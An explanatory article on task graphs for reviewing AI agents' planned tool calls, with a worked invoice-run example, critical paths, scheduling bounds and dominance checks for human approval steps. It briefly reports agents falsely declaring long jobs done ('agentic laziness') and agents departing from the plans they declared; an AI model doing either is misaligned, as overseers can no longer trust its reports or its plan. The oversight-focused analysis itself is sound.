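# Task Graphs for Reviewing the Work of AI Agents: What Dependency Structure Shows and What It Leaves Out

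## What is a task graph, and why would anyone review one?

A task graph describes a job as a set of steps, with arrows that show which steps must wait for which others. Engineers have used such graphs for decades to plan construction projects, compile software and run nightly data jobs. More recently they have appeared in AI agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal by making tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Some agents write out their steps before making any tool calls, so a person or another program can read the plan while it is still easy to change.

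The timing matters because some steps are hard to undo. In *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, a design proposal for agent software, Wei (2026) points out that an agent can freely repeat a request that only reads data, but not one that writes to a database. Similarly, an agent that has emailed the wrong invoice to four hundred customers can do little more than apologise.

### Steps, arrows and permitted orders

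Suppose a company's agent has to do the monthly invoice run, and proposes six steps.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Export orders | 4 | nothing |
| B | Fetch exchange rates | 1 | nothing |
| C | Compute invoices | 6 | A and B |
| D | Manager decides on approval | 10 | C |
| E | Post to ledger | 2 | C |
| F | Send invoices | 3 | D |

The last column gives five arrows: A → C, B → C, C → D, C → E and D → F. Each arrow points from the earlier step to the one that waits, though some tools draw them the other way round. Formally, the graph is a pair (S, R), where S is the set of steps and R is the set of ordered pairs (u, v) of steps in which v must wait for u.

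This graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Directed" means that every arrow points one way, and "acyclic" means that no trail of arrows leads back to its starting point. A cycle would leave tasks waiting for each other. If a planner added an arrow from F back to C, for example, C would wait for F, F for D, and D for C, so the agent would get stuck after exporting the orders and fetching the rates.

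An unfinished step is ready when every step it waits for has finished. If X is the set of finished steps, a step v outside X is ready when X contains every u with (u, v) in R. At the start of the invoice run, A and B are ready. C becomes ready once both have finished, D and E once C has finished, and F once D has finished. As long as every step that starts also finishes, a run of an acyclic graph cannot get stuck. A walk backwards along the arrows from any unfinished step, through other unfinished steps, cannot visit the same step twice, since that would be a cycle, so it must end at a ready step.

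That gives a simple recipe for running the whole job one step at a time, which Coetzee, Bhaskar and Necula (2012), in *A model and framework for reliable build systems*, state in three moves: run any step that has no incoming arrow, delete it from the graph, repeat. The resulting sequence is a topological order, meaning one in which each step comes after everything it waits for. The invoice graph permits six of them:

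- A, B, C, D, E, F
- A, B, C, D, F, E
- A, B, C, E, D, F
- B, A, C, D, E, F
- B, A, C, D, F, E
- B, A, C, E, D, F

Six steps with no arrows could run in 720 orders, and these five arrows rule out all but six. Without B → C, the graph would permit 18 orders, and in 12 of those the agent would compute the invoices before it had the exchange rates. An unnecessary arrow usually does less harm. As Wei notes, it slows the work by making independent steps wait for each other, but the result is still correct.

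The arrows do not all exist for the same reason. C takes in the orders from A and the rates from B, so A → C and B → C are data dependencies: one step uses another's output. The manager and the ledger both need the computed invoices, which makes C → D and C → E data dependencies too. D → F is different. The invoices that F sends come from C, and F could run perfectly well without any input from D. The arrow is there because the company wants a manager's decision before anything goes out, which makes it an ordering dependency. (F's need for C's output has no arrow of its own, but the path through D already makes F wait for C.)

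The two kinds of dependency usually look identical on the page. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of workflows built around language models, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) let an edge stand for a control, data or communication dependency. The difference matters to a reviewer because software can often work out a data dependency from the outputs a step lists as its inputs. But the inputs of "send invoices" don't show that a manager has to decide first, so somebody has to know the company's rules to identify that dependency.

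### Where the idea comes from

Project managers were early users of task graphs. In the late 1950s the US Navy, for its Polaris missile programme, and the chemical company DuPont each developed methods for charting which activities in a large project had to come before others, and people both read these charts and did the work.

With build tools, a program began to run the graph itself. Stuart Feldman created Make at Bell Labs in 1977, as Coetzee and colleagues recount. A developer lists the files to produce and the files each one depends on. Make derives an order from that list and can run independent steps at the same time. The order can be wrong if the list omits a dependency. Coetzee and colleagues give an example with two jobs, one that generates a file of definitions and one that compiles a program. A developer edits the program to use the generated file but forgets to add the dependency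 to the list. The graph is still a valid DAG. When Make runs the jobs one after another, the build works because the generating job happens to come first in the list. When Make runs them in parallel, the compiler may start before the file is ready, and the build then fails or produces the wrong program without warning.

Business process models brought people, departments and approvals into the same kind of diagram, and researchers formalized many of these models as Petri nets, a mathematical model of concurrent processes. Workflow engines such as Airflow, Luigi and Prefect then made declared graphs routine in data processing. The engine starts each step when its turn comes, records its state and retries it after a failure. Wei sees a large difference between these engines and agents in how steps fail. Steps in a conventional engine run ordinary code, which tends to fail visibly, through a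 crash or a lost connection. A step in an agent's graph may be a call to a language model, which can misread its instructions and still report that it has finished.

### Agents that have no graph

An agent can work without a task graph. In systems such as LLMCompiler, a model writes a graph of tool calls before the calls run, but the agent loop, in which the model picks one next action at a time, is more common. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model outputs either an answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model outputs an answer. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

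A loop could also do the invoice run. The model would request the orders, read them, request the rates, and compute the invoices. But the fact that C needs B would exist only in the model's context window, the text it can process at once, and the model would have to infer it from there at the right moment. No software would stop the model from computing the invoices early. In long sessions, the text in the window also changes, because Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version once it passes a size limit. A reviewer would also have no record of the dependencies to check before the run.

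Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and put 42 of them in the agent-loop category. The paper also argues that loops are harder to control than graphs. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments, so the count is better evidence of how common loops are than of how badly they perform. Loops are also easy to build, and each choice can take account of what has just happened. If the export in step A came back empty, a model in a loop could stop and report that, whereas a fixed graph would continue to the exchange rates and an approval request with no invoices to approve. Some loops also issue several tool calls at once, though the model decides each time which calls may run together.

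Adding a written plan to an agent's loop does not turn the loop into a graph. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its task plan, but the loop Bolin describes still runs whichever call the model outputs next. Written plans are also becoming less standard. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the tools for keeping a task list are on by default only for older models. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list, and a developer who wants to see one has to switch the tools on.

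Claude Code can also do the opposite, with the model writing a script that coordinates many subordinate agents and separate software executing it. Anthropic sums up the difference from turn-by-turn work as "who holds the plan". One reason to use a script is that a model that plans and executes in a single context window sometimes stops partway through a long job and declares it done, which Anthropic's *A harness for every task* calls "agentic laziness". A script also gives the user something to read. Depending on the permission settings, the command-line version of Claude Code shows the planned phases before the run and lets the user inspect the script. Because the script can contain loops and branches, it can express more than a DAG can.

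A written plan does not guarantee that anyone reads it. Claude Code has an experimental feature in which several sessions work as a team under a lead session, and some members must submit a plan before they start. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that the software approves the plan on arrival, without the lead reviewing it, although individual edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

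### What a reviewer might be asking

"Is this plan all right?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

**Is the graph well formed?** This question is only about the drawing: whether every arrow connects steps that exist, whether there is a cycle, and whether the run can reach every step. A program can check all three quickly without any information about invoices. The invoice graph passes. The version without B → C would also pass, and the build with the forgotten arrow did.

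To judge whether the graph describes an acceptable plan, the reviewer needs to know what the steps do and what the company wants. In two of the six permitted orders (A, B, C, E, D, F; B, A, C, E, D, F), the agent posts the invoices to the ledger before the manager has decided anything. Some companies would accept this because they book invoices first and correct the ledger later, but in others an auditor would object. The graph is well formed in either case. A company that wants the manager to decide first can add an arrow from D to E.

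One reason to review an agent's plan is that a bad plan can be worse than none. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent, with four language models and eight variations of the plan in its instructions. The standard plan helped the agent resolve more software issues, and a poor plan hurt its performance more than having no plan. But it can be hard to tell a good plan from a poor one by reading it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) had a language model grade plans for simulated household tasks, and the grades barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (the strongest correlation was 0.18). The grader was a fairly small model, and human reviewers may do better.

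An acceptable plan also needs permission before it can run. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for agent systems, treats the plan and the permission as separate objects. In this design, a plan becomes executable only after the system has attached the necessary policy and authority decisions to it, and a later change to the plan may reopen those decisions.

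**Will the run match the graph?** The other two answers don't help much with this question. Yue and colleagues distinguish the reusable template, the graph the system uses for one run, and the trace, the record of what happened. For the invoice job, these would be the standing monthly procedure, December's version of it, and a log showing that the exchange-rate service timed out twice on the 5th. The reviewer approves the procedure or December's version, but what customers receive depends on what happened during the run.

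The gap between an agent's plan and its actions can be wide. Oota and colleagues had three open-weight models each write a plan, then gave the plan back to the same model as text inside an ordinary agent loop. A rule-based checker passed a run if the agent's actions included the planned steps in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. Across household tasks, web-page tasks and software repairs, between 12 and 45 percent of runs passed, depending on the model and the task. On a second set of website tasks, 42 to 68 percent passed. Longer plans were followed less often. In the household tasks, 37 to 50 percent of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, and 5 to 21 percent passed when it had six or seven, about the size of the invoice run.

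Those numbers are rough. The checker agreed only modestly with two human annotators (kappa scores of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the annotators agreed with each other hardly more, at 0.35. The models were also well short of the strongest available in 2026. Still, the numbers would have to change a great deal for a plan in a prompt to look like a reliable forecast of the run.

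Reminders help somewhat. Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations. A firmer remedy is to have software, rather than the model, choose the next step. Oota and colleagues had software dispatch the steps according to the type of plan the model had chosen, which guaranteed that the steps followed the intended structure. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success rose from 48 to 72 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to about 42 percent on software repairs, but stayed at 46 or 47 percent on the fourth set. The shared task list in Claude Code's agent teams enforces order in a similar way. According to Anthropic, no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, so an agent could not claim "send invoices" while the manager was still deciding.

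## How do agents turn a request into a graph of tool calls?

In most designs, a language model writes the graph and ordinary software runs it. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) describes LLMCompiler, a system that looks for tool calls that can run at the same time. The idea comes from programming-language compilers, which do this for processor instructions. LLMCompiler consists of a planner, a task fetching unit and an executor.

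### From a question to a plan

The planner is a language model. Its prompt contains the user's request, a description of each available tool and, optionally, some sample plans. The prompt also contains instructions to write one task per line, numbered in increasing order. A task's inputs can be fixed values or the outputs of earlier tasks, which the planner writes as a dollar sign followed by the earlier task's number.

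One of the paper's examples asks how much Microsoft's market capitalisation would have to rise to exceed Apple's. A plan in this format could read:

```
1. search("Microsoft market cap")
2. search("Apple market cap")
3. math("$2 / $1")
4. finish()
```

The placeholders `$1` and `$2` in task 3 imply the arrows 1 → 3 and 2 → 3. A task may refer only to earlier tasks, so in a plan that follows this rule, every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one and there can be no cycles.

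The task fetching unit is a simple queue and needs no language model. It sends tasks 1 and 2 to the executor immediately, because neither needs another task's output. Suppose the searches return 3.0 trillion dollars for Microsoft and 3.3 trillion for Apple. The unit then replaces the placeholders in task 3 with these numbers, giving 3.3 / 3.0, and sends it to the executor. The executor passes each task to the right tool and runs tasks at the same time whenever it has several. A tool may be a calculator, a search engine, or another agent.

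The division gives 1.1, so Microsoft would have to grow by slightly more than 10 percent. The last line, `finish()`, calls a language model again to write the answer or decide that the job needs another plan.

### Streaming and replanning

The tools would normally sit idle while the planner writes a long plan. LLMCompiler can avoid this by streaming the plan, so the fetching unit releases task 1 while the planner is still writing task 3. On ParallelQA, a set of 113 questions that need both searches and calculations, streaming cut the average time from 21.7 to 16.7 seconds. It saved less than 0.2 seconds on two other sets, where the tools were faster.

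Streaming makes review harder because the first tool calls may finish before the plan is complete. This hardly matters for a web search, but it does for sending invoices. If someone has to approve the whole plan first, the system can't use streaming, and the tool calls start later.

An agent can't plan some requests completely at the start. One test question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The agent has to identify her before it can search for her career, so the planner writes a plan with only the first search, then writes another once it has her name.

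In the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic, planning can take several rounds. The tasks in each round propose operations, rate the results and select the most promising ones. If none has reached 24, the planner writes a new graph for the next round. In the sample plans the planner receives, the first graph has three tasks before `finish()` and the next has eleven, so someone who approved the first graph would have seen only a small part of the job.

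### Gains over an agent loop

In late 2023, Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, an agent loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call. The largest savings came on Movie Recommendation, a set of 500 questions that each ask which of four films is most like another four. For each question, the agent has to look up eight films, and no search depends on another. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the average time fell from 20.5 to 5.5 seconds (a factor of 3.7), and the cost of a thousand questions fell from 20.46 to 3.04 dollars (a factor of 6.7). The largest accuracy gain over ReAct that the paper highlights came on ParallelQA with the open model Llama 2 70B, where accuracy rose from 59.6 to 68.1 percent.

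With eight independent searches, the speed-up was 3.7 times rather than eight because LLMCompiler runs the searches in parallel but still plans them one after another. Suppose each of N tasks takes p seconds to plan and e seconds to run. A loop takes N(p + e) seconds, while LLMCompiler without streaming takes about Np + e. The speed-up approaches N when the tools are slow and planning is quick, and it almost disappears when planning takes most of the time. On the film questions, planning and writing the answer took 3.5 of the 5.5 seconds.

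The gains should be read as historical results, partly because some of them came from flaws in the models of the time. The original ReAct answered about 85 percent of the film questions before it had looked up all eight films, and extra instructions only partly fixed this. OpenAI had also just introduced a way for its models to request several tool calls at once. A system using that feature needed 7.4 seconds for the film questions, so most of the time saving was available without a graph of the whole job, although LLMCompiler still cost half as much as that system.

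A newer comparison is less favourable to graphs. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) tested two systems at the software company SAP on 208 simulated business scenarios. One planned a graph of calls to specialist agents, and the other was a version of ReAct that could call several agents at once. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their main model and were scored on the share of expected facts that appeared in the final answer.

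With fewer than ten agents to choose from, the graph system and ReAct each did better on two of the four scenario types. With 20 to 80 agents, the graph system did better on all four. With 200, ReAct did better on three and tied on the fourth, and its lead was widest (59 to 32 percent) in scenarios where an agent's first reply was incomplete. ReAct was cheaper at every size. With fewer than ten agents, the graph system cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as ReAct, the reverse of the 2023 result.

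This comparison is evidence against assuming that a planned graph will be cheaper or better than a current agent loop. It doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, though, because the two systems also differed in how they found agents and recovered from failures. The results at 200 agents varied widely between scenarios. A stronger reason to plan a graph is what a person or program can do with the plan before it runs.

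### When the planner draws an arrow

LLMCompiler's notation can express only one kind of arrow, where a task uses another task's output. In that notation, a planner might write the invoice run like this:

```
1. export_orders()
2. fetch_rates()
3. compute_invoices($1, $2)
4. request_approval($3)
5. post_to_ledger($3)
6. send_invoices($3)
7. finish()
```

All the data dependencies are there, but the arrow from the manager's decision to sending the invoices is missing. Tasks 4, 5 and 6 all become ready when task 3 finishes, so customers could receive their invoices while the manager is still reading the request. The developer could prevent this by making the sending tool require an approval code from task 4. The last task would then read `send_invoices($3, $4)`, which would turn the ordering dependency into a data dependency. The tool would also have to check that the code wasn't a refusal.

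In *Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each step consists of an input, a tool and an output, and an arrow also means only that one step's output forms part of another's input. The SAP planner can list dependencies separately from a step's inputs, but its prompt limits these to cases where the later agent cannot start without a specific value from the earlier one, and excludes context that would merely be "nice to have".

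The SAP rule is reasonable because an unnecessary arrow makes agents wait. LLMCompiler's prompt likewise calls for as much parallel work as possible. But a planner that took the SAP rule literally would leave out the approval arrow, because the sending agent has everything it needs as soon as the invoices exist. Both prompts encourage the planner to draw fewer arrows, which makes it more likely to omit a necessary one, a more serious mistake than adding an unnecessary one.

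Dhanyamraju and colleagues argue instead that the specialist agents should enforce the rules of their own field, such as spending limits and who has to sign, and that the orchestrator should pause the task while a person decides. This could work well, but it makes the graph harder to interpret. A reviewer who sees no approval step can't tell whether the company forgot to include one or an agent will request approval later.

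### How much goes into one step

Atomic Task Graph starts with a few large steps and breaks them into smaller ones. In one example, a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Beijing and some travel advice. The model first splits this into three steps: get the weather, work out what the traveller needs, and write the advice. It then replaces each step with a smaller graph, such as one that calls a weather service and picks out the relevant features, until every step is a single tool call. Each smaller graph must accept the same inputs as the step it replaces and produce a compatible output, so the rest of the plan doesn't have to change.

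The system keeps every intermediate graph. When steps fail, it uses this history to find the smallest earlier step that they all came from, and replans only the affected part. A reviewer might also use the history to read the three-step version first and then look inside the steps that seem risky, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this.

The results come from small, fairly old models. On simulated household tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 64 percent with Atomic Task Graph and 3 percent with ReAct, while GPT-4 with ReAct scored 41 percent. The method may help much less with a model that can already do the tasks. The paper also acknowledges that the method adds overhead on simple tasks.

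With stronger models, a planner may hardly divide the work at all. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a planner can assign a graph of tasks to several workers, each a complete agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The system passed 83 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, but 87 of the 89 graphs contained a single task. So did 523 of the 525 graphs for a set of medical questions, and the 614 graphs together contained only one arrow.

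The good score is therefore very weak evidence about the value of graphs. Joshi and colleagues' instructions give the whole answer to a medical question to one worker so that it stays consistent, and each command-line task to one worker so that workers don't overwrite each other's files. A graph with one box labelled "do the invoice run" would be accurate, but the reviewer would learn nothing from it about the manager or the ledger.

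### Checks before the run

Before it runs a graph, the execution harness of Joshi and colleagues checks that:

- every task has the required fields and a unique identifier
- every dependency refers to a task that exists
- there is no cycle
- the graph is within a size limit
- each task uses only permitted agent software and capabilities

If a check fails, the planner receives an error message and can correct the graph. A misspelt reference to the approval step would fail the second check. The last check covers more than the shape of the graph, since it can stop a worker from receiving a capability the operator hasn't allowed.

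The SAP system also checks for cycles, broken references and unreachable starting points, because a malformed plan would otherwise fail only after some of its steps had run. But a wrong arrow can pass all of these checks, since a plan that uses `$2` instead of `$1` can still be well formed. In three of LLMCompiler's 36 failures on ParallelQA, the planner gave a task the wrong task number as its input. Most of the other failures happened inside a step, for example when the calculator tool mishandled a unit conversion.

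Atomic Task Graph also checks the plan's content through what it calls a thought experiment. The language model simulates the run and checks for missing steps, unsuitable tools and outputs that don't fit the next step's input. With Mistral-7B, the check flagged between 19 and 27 percent of plans, depending on the benchmark, and in most settings over 74 percent of the failures it predicted were real. Without the thought experiment, the score on the household tasks fell by about 5 points, from 56. The check is useful, but the model is reviewing its own plan and may well miss the same problem twice.

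### What the formats record

Graph Harness, Wei's proposed design, requires more information in a plan than the others do. Its plan is a tuple (id, version, V, E, σ, κ), where V is the set of steps and E is the set of arrows. The function σ specifies each step's action, the rules for retrying it and the seriousness of its side effects. The output contract κ states what the whole plan must produce. Each step also has its own contract, time limit and maximum number of retries.

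The steps and arrows of a version cannot change, so if the system needs a different graph during the run, it has to create a new version. A manager can therefore approve version 3 and later check the log to see whether it is what ran. The SAP system instead lets a replanner edit the remaining graph during the run, and in the execution harness, follow-up tasks extend the graph. Both systems keep the completed work, but neither paper describes numbered versions that an approval could refer to.

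Nobody has yet shown that Graph Harness works in practice. Wei proposes an experiment with seven groups, most of which add one feature to the previous group (a planner, then a graph, then ways to recover from failure), but hasn't built the system or run the experiment. In the paper's survey of agent projects, only about 5 percent used a graph to control the run, which suggests that graphs are uncommon. Wei warns that the selection of projects, narrowed from 340 software repositories, was subjective, so the figure is rough.

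The table shows what a reviewer would find in each format, as the papers describe them.

| Design | Recorded for each step | Meaning of an arrow | No separate field for |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMCompiler (Kim and colleagues) | Number, tool, arguments | The later step uses the earlier step's output | Purpose, expected output, side effects |
| Atomic Task Graph (Zhang and colleagues) | Input, tool, output | The later step uses the earlier step's output | Purpose, side effects, retry limit |
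| SAP orchestrator (Dhanyamraju and colleagues) | Agent and task; optionally the data needed, constraints, expected output and dependencies | The later agent needs a value from the earlier one | Side effects, time limit, permitted tools |
| Execution harness (Joshi and colleagues) | Instructions, agent software, capabilities, dependencies | The earlier step must succeed first | Side effects, reason for an arrow |
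| Graph Harness (Wei) | Action, retry rules, side-effect level, time limit, output contract | The later step waits for all of its predecessors, or for any one of them | Purpose, reason for an arrow |

In LLMCompiler and Atomic Task Graph, every arrow carries data, so the reviewer knows why each one exists. However, a rule such as "approval first" has no arrow unless somebody turns it into data. The execution harness and Graph Harness can include such a rule, but their arrows don't show which kind of dependency each one represents.

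The SAP planner must name an agent and a task for each step, but it can leave out the constraints and the expected output. During the run, a smaller language model uses the task description and the results so far to write the agent's message, which differs somewhat from the text in the plan. LLMCompiler's prompt forbids comments in the plan, so its planner isn't allowed to add explanations.

None of the five formats has a field for how long a step should take. Graph Harness comes closest with its time limit, but that only shows when the software will stop waiting. If the manager's decision had a 60-minute limit, the answer could come after 10 minutes or 59.

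## What does a task graph reveal about parallelism and order?

The arrows in a task graph show which steps must come before others and which can run at the same time. They don't show how long each step takes, so a reviewer estimating the running time has to get the durations elsewhere, such as from the logs of earlier runs. The invoice run has six steps: A (export, 4 minutes), B (exchange rates, 1 minute), C (computing the invoices, 6 minutes), D (the manager's decision, 10 minutes), E (ledger, 2 minutes) and F (sending, 3 minutes). Its arrows are A → C, B → C, C → D, C → E and D → F.

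### Total work and the critical path

The total work, W, is the sum of all the durations, which is how long one worker would need to do the steps one after another. For the invoice run, W is 26 minutes. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps with the longest total duration. Here it is A → C → D → F, and its length, L, is 4 + 6 + 10 + 3 = 23 minutes. (Many texts write C for this length, but C is already a step in the invoice run.)

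A program can find L by going through the steps in any permitted order and calculating the earliest time each one could finish. A step's earliest finish time is its duration plus the latest finish time among the steps it waits for. These times are minute 4 for A, 1 for B, 10 for C, 20 for D, 12 for E and 23 for F. L is the largest of them, 23 minutes.

The run can't take less than 23 minutes, however many agents the company adds, because each step on the critical path has to wait for the one before it. The speed-up over a single worker is therefore at most W/L = 26/23, or about 1.13.

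The manager's decision takes 10 of the 23 minutes, so the run would take 10 minutes even if all the software ran instantly. Speeding up the exchange-rate step would save nothing. B could take 4 minutes instead of 1, or E could take 13 instead of 2, without delaying the end. The estimated speed-up depends mostly on how long the manager takes, which is the hardest duration to predict. If the manager took four hours to answer, W would be 256 minutes and L 253, and the maximum speed-up would fall to 1.01.

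Even without a manager, agents can often do little of their work in parallel. *SPORK* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up agents, reports that only 15 to 25 percent of tool calls could run in parallel with the call before them. The figure comes from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs. The eight independent film searches on which LLMCompiler did so well are an unusually favourable case.

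A high W/L also doesn't prove that the parallel work is useful. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that can hand parts of a question to several subagents at once. They measured work in steps instead of minutes. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the total number of steps was between 1.39 and 1.71 times the number on the critical path, depending on the model. Ling-3-Flash had a ratio of 1.69, but its accuracy fell from 59 to 58 percent when it could use subagents. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest ratio, 1.39, and its accuracy rose from 67.4 to 75.3 percent. Wu and colleagues point out that redundant subagents can inflate the ratio, because they add to the total work without necessarily lengthening the critical path.

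### How many workers are worth having?

With p workers, the running time T has an upper limit known as Graham's bound:

T ≤ W/p + (1 − 1/p)L

The reasoning goes back to Graham's *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (1966). The last step to finish in a run had to wait for all its prerequisites. Between the end of the prerequisite that finished last and the start of that step, every worker must have been busy, because an idle worker would have started the step. Repeating this back to the beginning of the run gives a chain of dependent steps, and whenever none of them is running, all p workers are busy with other steps. If the chain takes K minutes, the other steps add up to W − K minutes of work, which can keep all p workers busy for at most (W − K)/p minutes. The run therefore lasts at most K + (W − K)/p minutes. K can't be larger than L, so replacing K with L gives the bound.

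For two workers, the bound is 26/2 + 23/2 = 24.5 minutes. The run would take 23, with one worker doing A, C, D and F while the other does B and E. The bound is higher because it allows for B and E delaying the critical path. He, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths*, call the bound "rather pessimistic in most cases" and derive a tighter one that accounts for several long paths.

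Graham's bound holds only if no worker stays idle while a step is ready and any worker can do any step. The invoice run doesn't meet the second condition because only the manager can do D. One agent and one manager would need 24 minutes: 11 for A, B and C, then 10 for the decision, during which the agent posts to the ledger, and 3 for sending. A second agent would save one minute.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, a benchmark that simulates plans for teams of agents, use a measure called k99. It is the smallest number of workers that achieves 99 percent of the greatest possible time saving. If T(k) is the running time with k workers, k99 is the smallest k for which

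T(k) ≤ L + 0.01(W − L)

The right-hand side is 23.03 minutes for the invoice run. One worker takes 26 minutes and two take 23, so k99 is 2. Ren and colleagues divide k99 by the number of steps and call the result natural parallelism, which here is 2/6, or about 0.33. A reviewer also needs W/L, because someone who saw only k99 might think a second worker would save a lot of time, when it saves at most 3 minutes out of 26.

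Plans written by language models can run much slower than the critical path allows. In simulations by Ren and colleagues, nine models assigned the steps of a given graph to agents. A speed score compared the critical path with the simulated running time, where 1 means the plan is as fast as the graph allows. The models' average scores were between 0.64 and 0.74 for graphs of 10 steps. For graphs of 100 steps they were between 0.36 and 0.41, although the models could use up to 100 agents. Steps assigned to the same agent had to run one at a time, and agents lost time condensing their context when it overflowed.

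Real runs can be slower still. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without the ability to start subagents. Subagents increased the average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Even when an agent solved the task both ways, the run with subagents was faster in only 102 of 366 cases.

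Sometimes the subagents worked on the wrong thing. In one task, Kimi Code was asked to rebuild a tool that highlights log files. It assigned 17 subagents to investigate how the original behaved and none to write the replacement, and the main agent waited for their reports before starting on it. The run ended while the main agent was still planning the code, and the run passed none of the 785 tests. A task graph would show the 17 investigations in parallel, but writing the code would still come after them on the critical path.

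### Which step comes first?

A step u is an ancestor of a step v if a path of arrows leads from u to v. A, B, C and D are ancestors of F. An ancestor always comes first, because each step on the path can start only after the one before it has finished.

If neither of two steps is an ancestor of the other, as with D and E, they can run in either order. D isn't among E's ancestors, so all of E's ancestors can run first, then E, then everything else, including D. The same argument with D and E swapped shows that D can run before E. The ancestor test therefore finds every guarantee of order that the arrows provide.

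The six steps form 15 pairs, and the arrows fix the order of 12. The other three are A and B, D and E, and E and F. A reviewer can check whether the order within each of these pairs matters to the company. It surely doesn't for A and B, but it might for D and E. The timing makes this more of a concern, because with two workers both steps start at minute 10 and the ledger entry is complete at minute 12, eight minutes before the manager decides.

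The ancestor test relies on every step running, but many agent workflows contain alternative branches, so some steps may not run. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes graphs with routers, which select the next branch, and human checkpoints, which pause the run for approval. Suppose the company decides that invoice runs below 1,000 dollars don't need approval, and adds a router after C that leads either to D or directly to F. D is still an ancestor of F because the path C → D → F still exists, but in a run below 1,000 dollars the agent sends the invoices without approval.

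The right test for such a graph is dominance. A step d dominates a step v if every path from the start to v passes through d. To check this, a program can delete d and search for a path from the start to v. In the example, deleting D leaves the path from C to F intact, so D doesn't dominate F and approval isn't guaranteed.

*Agentproof* (2026), which presents a method for checking agent workflows before they run, includes a version of this test. The program removes every human step and searches for a path that still reaches a tool listed as sensitive. This shows whether every route involves a person, but not whether it is the right person. If a clerk confirmed the currency on the route for small invoice runs, the workflow would pass. Dominance also shows only that the run went through the manager's step, not that the manager said yes.

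Dominance would give misleading results for the original invoice graph. A doesn't dominate C there, because the path from B to C avoids A, yet C always waits for A. Adding an arrow from C to F would change nothing in the original, since F already waits for C through D, but in the branching version that arrow lets the run skip the manager. A reviewer has to know whether an arrow means "must wait for" or "may continue to" before choosing a test, and some designs mix the two. Wei's Graph Harness, for example, lets a step wait for any one of several predecessors, so an ancestor may never run.

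### How far could a bad output spread?

Following the arrows forwards from a step leads to every step that its output could affect. If the exchange rates are wrong, the error can reach C, D, E and F. A wrong ledger entry affects no other step in the graph. Following the arrows backwards from a faulty result leads to the steps that could have caused it. If a customer complains about an invoice, the cause may lie in A, B, C, D or F itself, but the arrows give no reason to suspect E.

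Tracing an error through only the data dependencies would miss F, the most important step in the invoice graph. F uses the invoices from C, but the only path from C to F ends with D → F, an ordering dependency. The search would stop at D and E, and the emails would wrongly appear safe. Following every arrow avoids this mistake but includes some steps that the error won't reach, since an approval doesn't carry exchange rates.

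The result is only a list of steps that might be affected, since the manager may, for instance, notice the wrong rates and refuse. Errors can also spread in ways the graph has no arrow for, such as through a shared file.

The list and the durations together can help someone respond to a problem during a run. If an employee discovers at minute 15 that the rates are wrong, the agent will already have computed the invoices and posted them to the ledger. The manager will still be deciding, so there will be time to stop the emails, but somebody will have to correct the ledger.

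### One arrow too many, or one too few

If a worker is free for every ready step, an unnecessary arrow lengthens the run only when it creates a path longer than the current critical path. With an arrow from A to B, the exchange-rate step couldn't start until the export finished, and the path A → B → C → D → F would take 24 minutes instead of 23. An arrow from D to E would add no time if the company had two agents and a manager. The ledger entry would start at minute 20 and finish at 22, before the last invoice goes out, so requiring approval before anything reaches the ledger would not delay the run. With only one agent, the same arrow would lengthen the run from 24 minutes to 26, because the agent would have to do both E and F after the decision.

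Waiting can do more damage when there is a deadline. In another task that Li and colleagues studied, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, and the main agent waited for all of them to finish. Two subagents finished after about 22 and 27 minutes, but the main agent didn't check or combine their work before time ran out. The program passed 92 of 440 tests. Most of that waiting was unnecessary, because checking one command didn't depend on the other 21.

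Removing an unnecessary arrow can also make a run longer. Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with nine tasks that take 12 time units on three processors. Without some of the arrows, they take 16. The processors work down a fixed priority list, and the longest task, which takes 9 units, is last on it. With fewer arrows, more of the short tasks are ready early, so the long one starts later. Adding a fourth processor to the original graph also lengthens the run, to 15 units. Graham proved that if the number of workers stays at p, removing arrows can't lengthen a run by more than a factor of 2 − 1/p. It can't lengthen the run at all if a worker is free for every ready step.

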